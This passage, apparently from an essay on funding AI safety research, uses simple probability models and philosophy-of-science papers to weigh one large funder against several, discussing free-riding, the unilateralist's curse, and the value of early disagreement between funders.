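The Alignment Project's main weakness is that it may not last. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A test is useful only if some funder can act on the result, so the value of these 60 projects depends partly on whether anyone will fund the next stage of those that succeed.

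A smaller group can share a single call for proposals. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call by Astralis Foundation in collaboration with Macroscopic, offered researchers and builders around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, with a final decision within eight weeks. Few funders cover this subject, so the call could well pay for first tests of ideas. Two funders can agree on a subject much more easily than sixteen can, but they bring less variety of judgement.

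### One fund or several?

The simplest way to end free-riding is to merge the funds. In the running example, a single fund with all four budgets would abandon a good agenda 7% of the time, compared with 13% for two equal funds that each counted only their own returns. Merging would also avoid duplicate paperwork and prevent two funders from filling the same gap.

These calculations assume that every funder considers the agenda. A large fund may overlook it or feel unable to support it. Suppose that each fund has a 20% chance of passing over a good agenda for one of these reasons, and that two funds make such mistakes independently.

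| | Both or only fund rules it out | Chance of missing a good agenda |
|---|---|---|
| One fund with four budgets | 20% | 25% |
| Two funds with two budgets each | 4% | 16% |

*Calculated from the running example, with a starting belief of 30%. The two funds count only their own returns.*

In this case two funds do better than a merged fund, even though they free-ride on each other. A merger would reduce the number of good agendas missed only if a single fund had less than a 7% chance of ruling out a good agenda, and it is hard to believe that any grantmaker is that reliable. The two funds would do better still if they cared about each other's returns.

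The benefit of a second fund depends largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had a 60% chance of overlooking whatever the first overlooked, the chance of missing a good agenda would rise to 23%. If that overlap were above about 70%, the advantage of having two funds would disappear. A new foundation that hired its staff from Coefficient Giving and consulted the same advisers could easily be that similar. It would also take experienced people away from a field that has too few of them. A second fund is most valuable if it recruits from elsewhere, although inexperienced grantmakers will probably make worse decisions for the first few years.

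There are other arguments for having two large funders instead of one twice as big. Researchers who depend on a single funder have a reason to propose what they expect it to like, so some agendas may never be proposed. A dominant funder can also fail suddenly. When the FTX Foundation collapsed in 2022, many grantees lost money they had been counting on, even though it was far from the only funder in the field. An organisation that is good at evaluating a $100 million grant may also be slow and demanding when a researcher wants $100,000 to try something for six months.

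A merged fund could deal with some of these problems by giving individual staff members small budgets, as SFF does with its Speculators, and letting them make grants that their colleagues dislike. But the staff would still share one reputation and the same donors, so none of them could make a grant that the donors consider too embarrassing.

### When the most optimistic funder decides

Having more funders also creates a danger that free-riding models leave out. If any funder can support a project alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It is most serious when a project could do harm, such as safety research that also shows people how to build more dangerous systems.

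Suppose a project would do either 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Each funder estimates the project's value with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and supports the project if its estimate is above zero.

| Who decides | A harmful project goes ahead | A beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Either of two can fund it alone | 29% | 97% |
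| Any of five can fund it alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Both of two must agree | 3% | 71% |
| Five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

With five funders acting independently, a harmful project is more than three times as likely to go ahead as with one. But if the five compare their estimates first, they fund far fewer harmful projects and reject far fewer good ones than a single funder does. This is the best argument against merging funders to avoid the curse. A sole funder doesn't have to worry that a more optimistic one will back a project it rejected, but it has no peers to point out when its own estimate is too high. A handful of large funders that talk to each other should be safer than either a sole funder or a hundred small ones.

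Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share their reasons and give weight to what the group as a whole would choose. But in ordinary research, where the worst an agenda can do is waste a grant, disagreement isn't necessarily a reason to refuse. As in the earlier example of copying, one favourable and one unfavourable impression can cancel out, leaving two funders with a 30% belief that the agenda is good. They should then test it if a good agenda would be worth five times the cost of the test, but not if it would be worth only two and a half times.

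So funders could reasonably use two rules. For projects that might do harm, each funder would check with the others and hold back if most objected. For projects that might only fail, one enthusiastic funder would be enough to go ahead, and the others could still contribute to the cost.

### How long should funders disagree?

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, the philosophers of science Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated scientists who choose between methods, learn from each other's results, and can sometimes try a method that currently looks worse. Each scientist benefits when others try such methods, so scientists left to themselves try them too rarely. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that institutions could sometimes improve science by encouraging unpopular, risky work. Their simulations support the economists' result with a different kind of model, but neither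 the simulations nor the economists' equations test real behaviour.

Zollman's earlier paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), describes a failure that can happen without free-riding. If everyone sees every result immediately, a few unlucky early experiments can persuade the whole community to abandon the better method. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers mostly dropped it after a large 1954 study failed to find the bacteria, and returned to it only in the 1980s.

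Suppose that a new method works 60% of the time, the old one works 50% of the time, and a funder will drop the new one if it succeeds in four or fewer of its first ten trials. Bad luck alone will produce such results about 17% of the time. If every funder follows the same ten trials, they will all drop the better method when this happens. If two funders each finish ten trials of their own before they talk, both will get results that bad only about 3% of the time. This requires ten more trials, which are wasted if the method is bad.

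In Zollman's simulations, either limited communication or stubborn initial opinions can keep a good method from being abandoned too early. When scientists have both, they keep disagreeing and take far too long to settle on the better method. Disagreement is useful early on, but it should end once there is enough evidence. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports later simulations in which limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the community is small and the methods are hard to tell apart. Research funding may well be one of those cases, since a few funders have to judge agendas from a handful of ambiguous results.

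This favours sharing the cost of tests while keeping the first judgements separate. Funders could pay into a common pool for exploratory grants, let each member's evaluators choose some of them without a vote, and wait until those projects had produced something before trying to agree on which agendas to continue. The S-process already does the first half of this. But its recommenders revise their numbers as they discuss them, so a persuasive sceptic can talk an enthusiast out of funding a good test.
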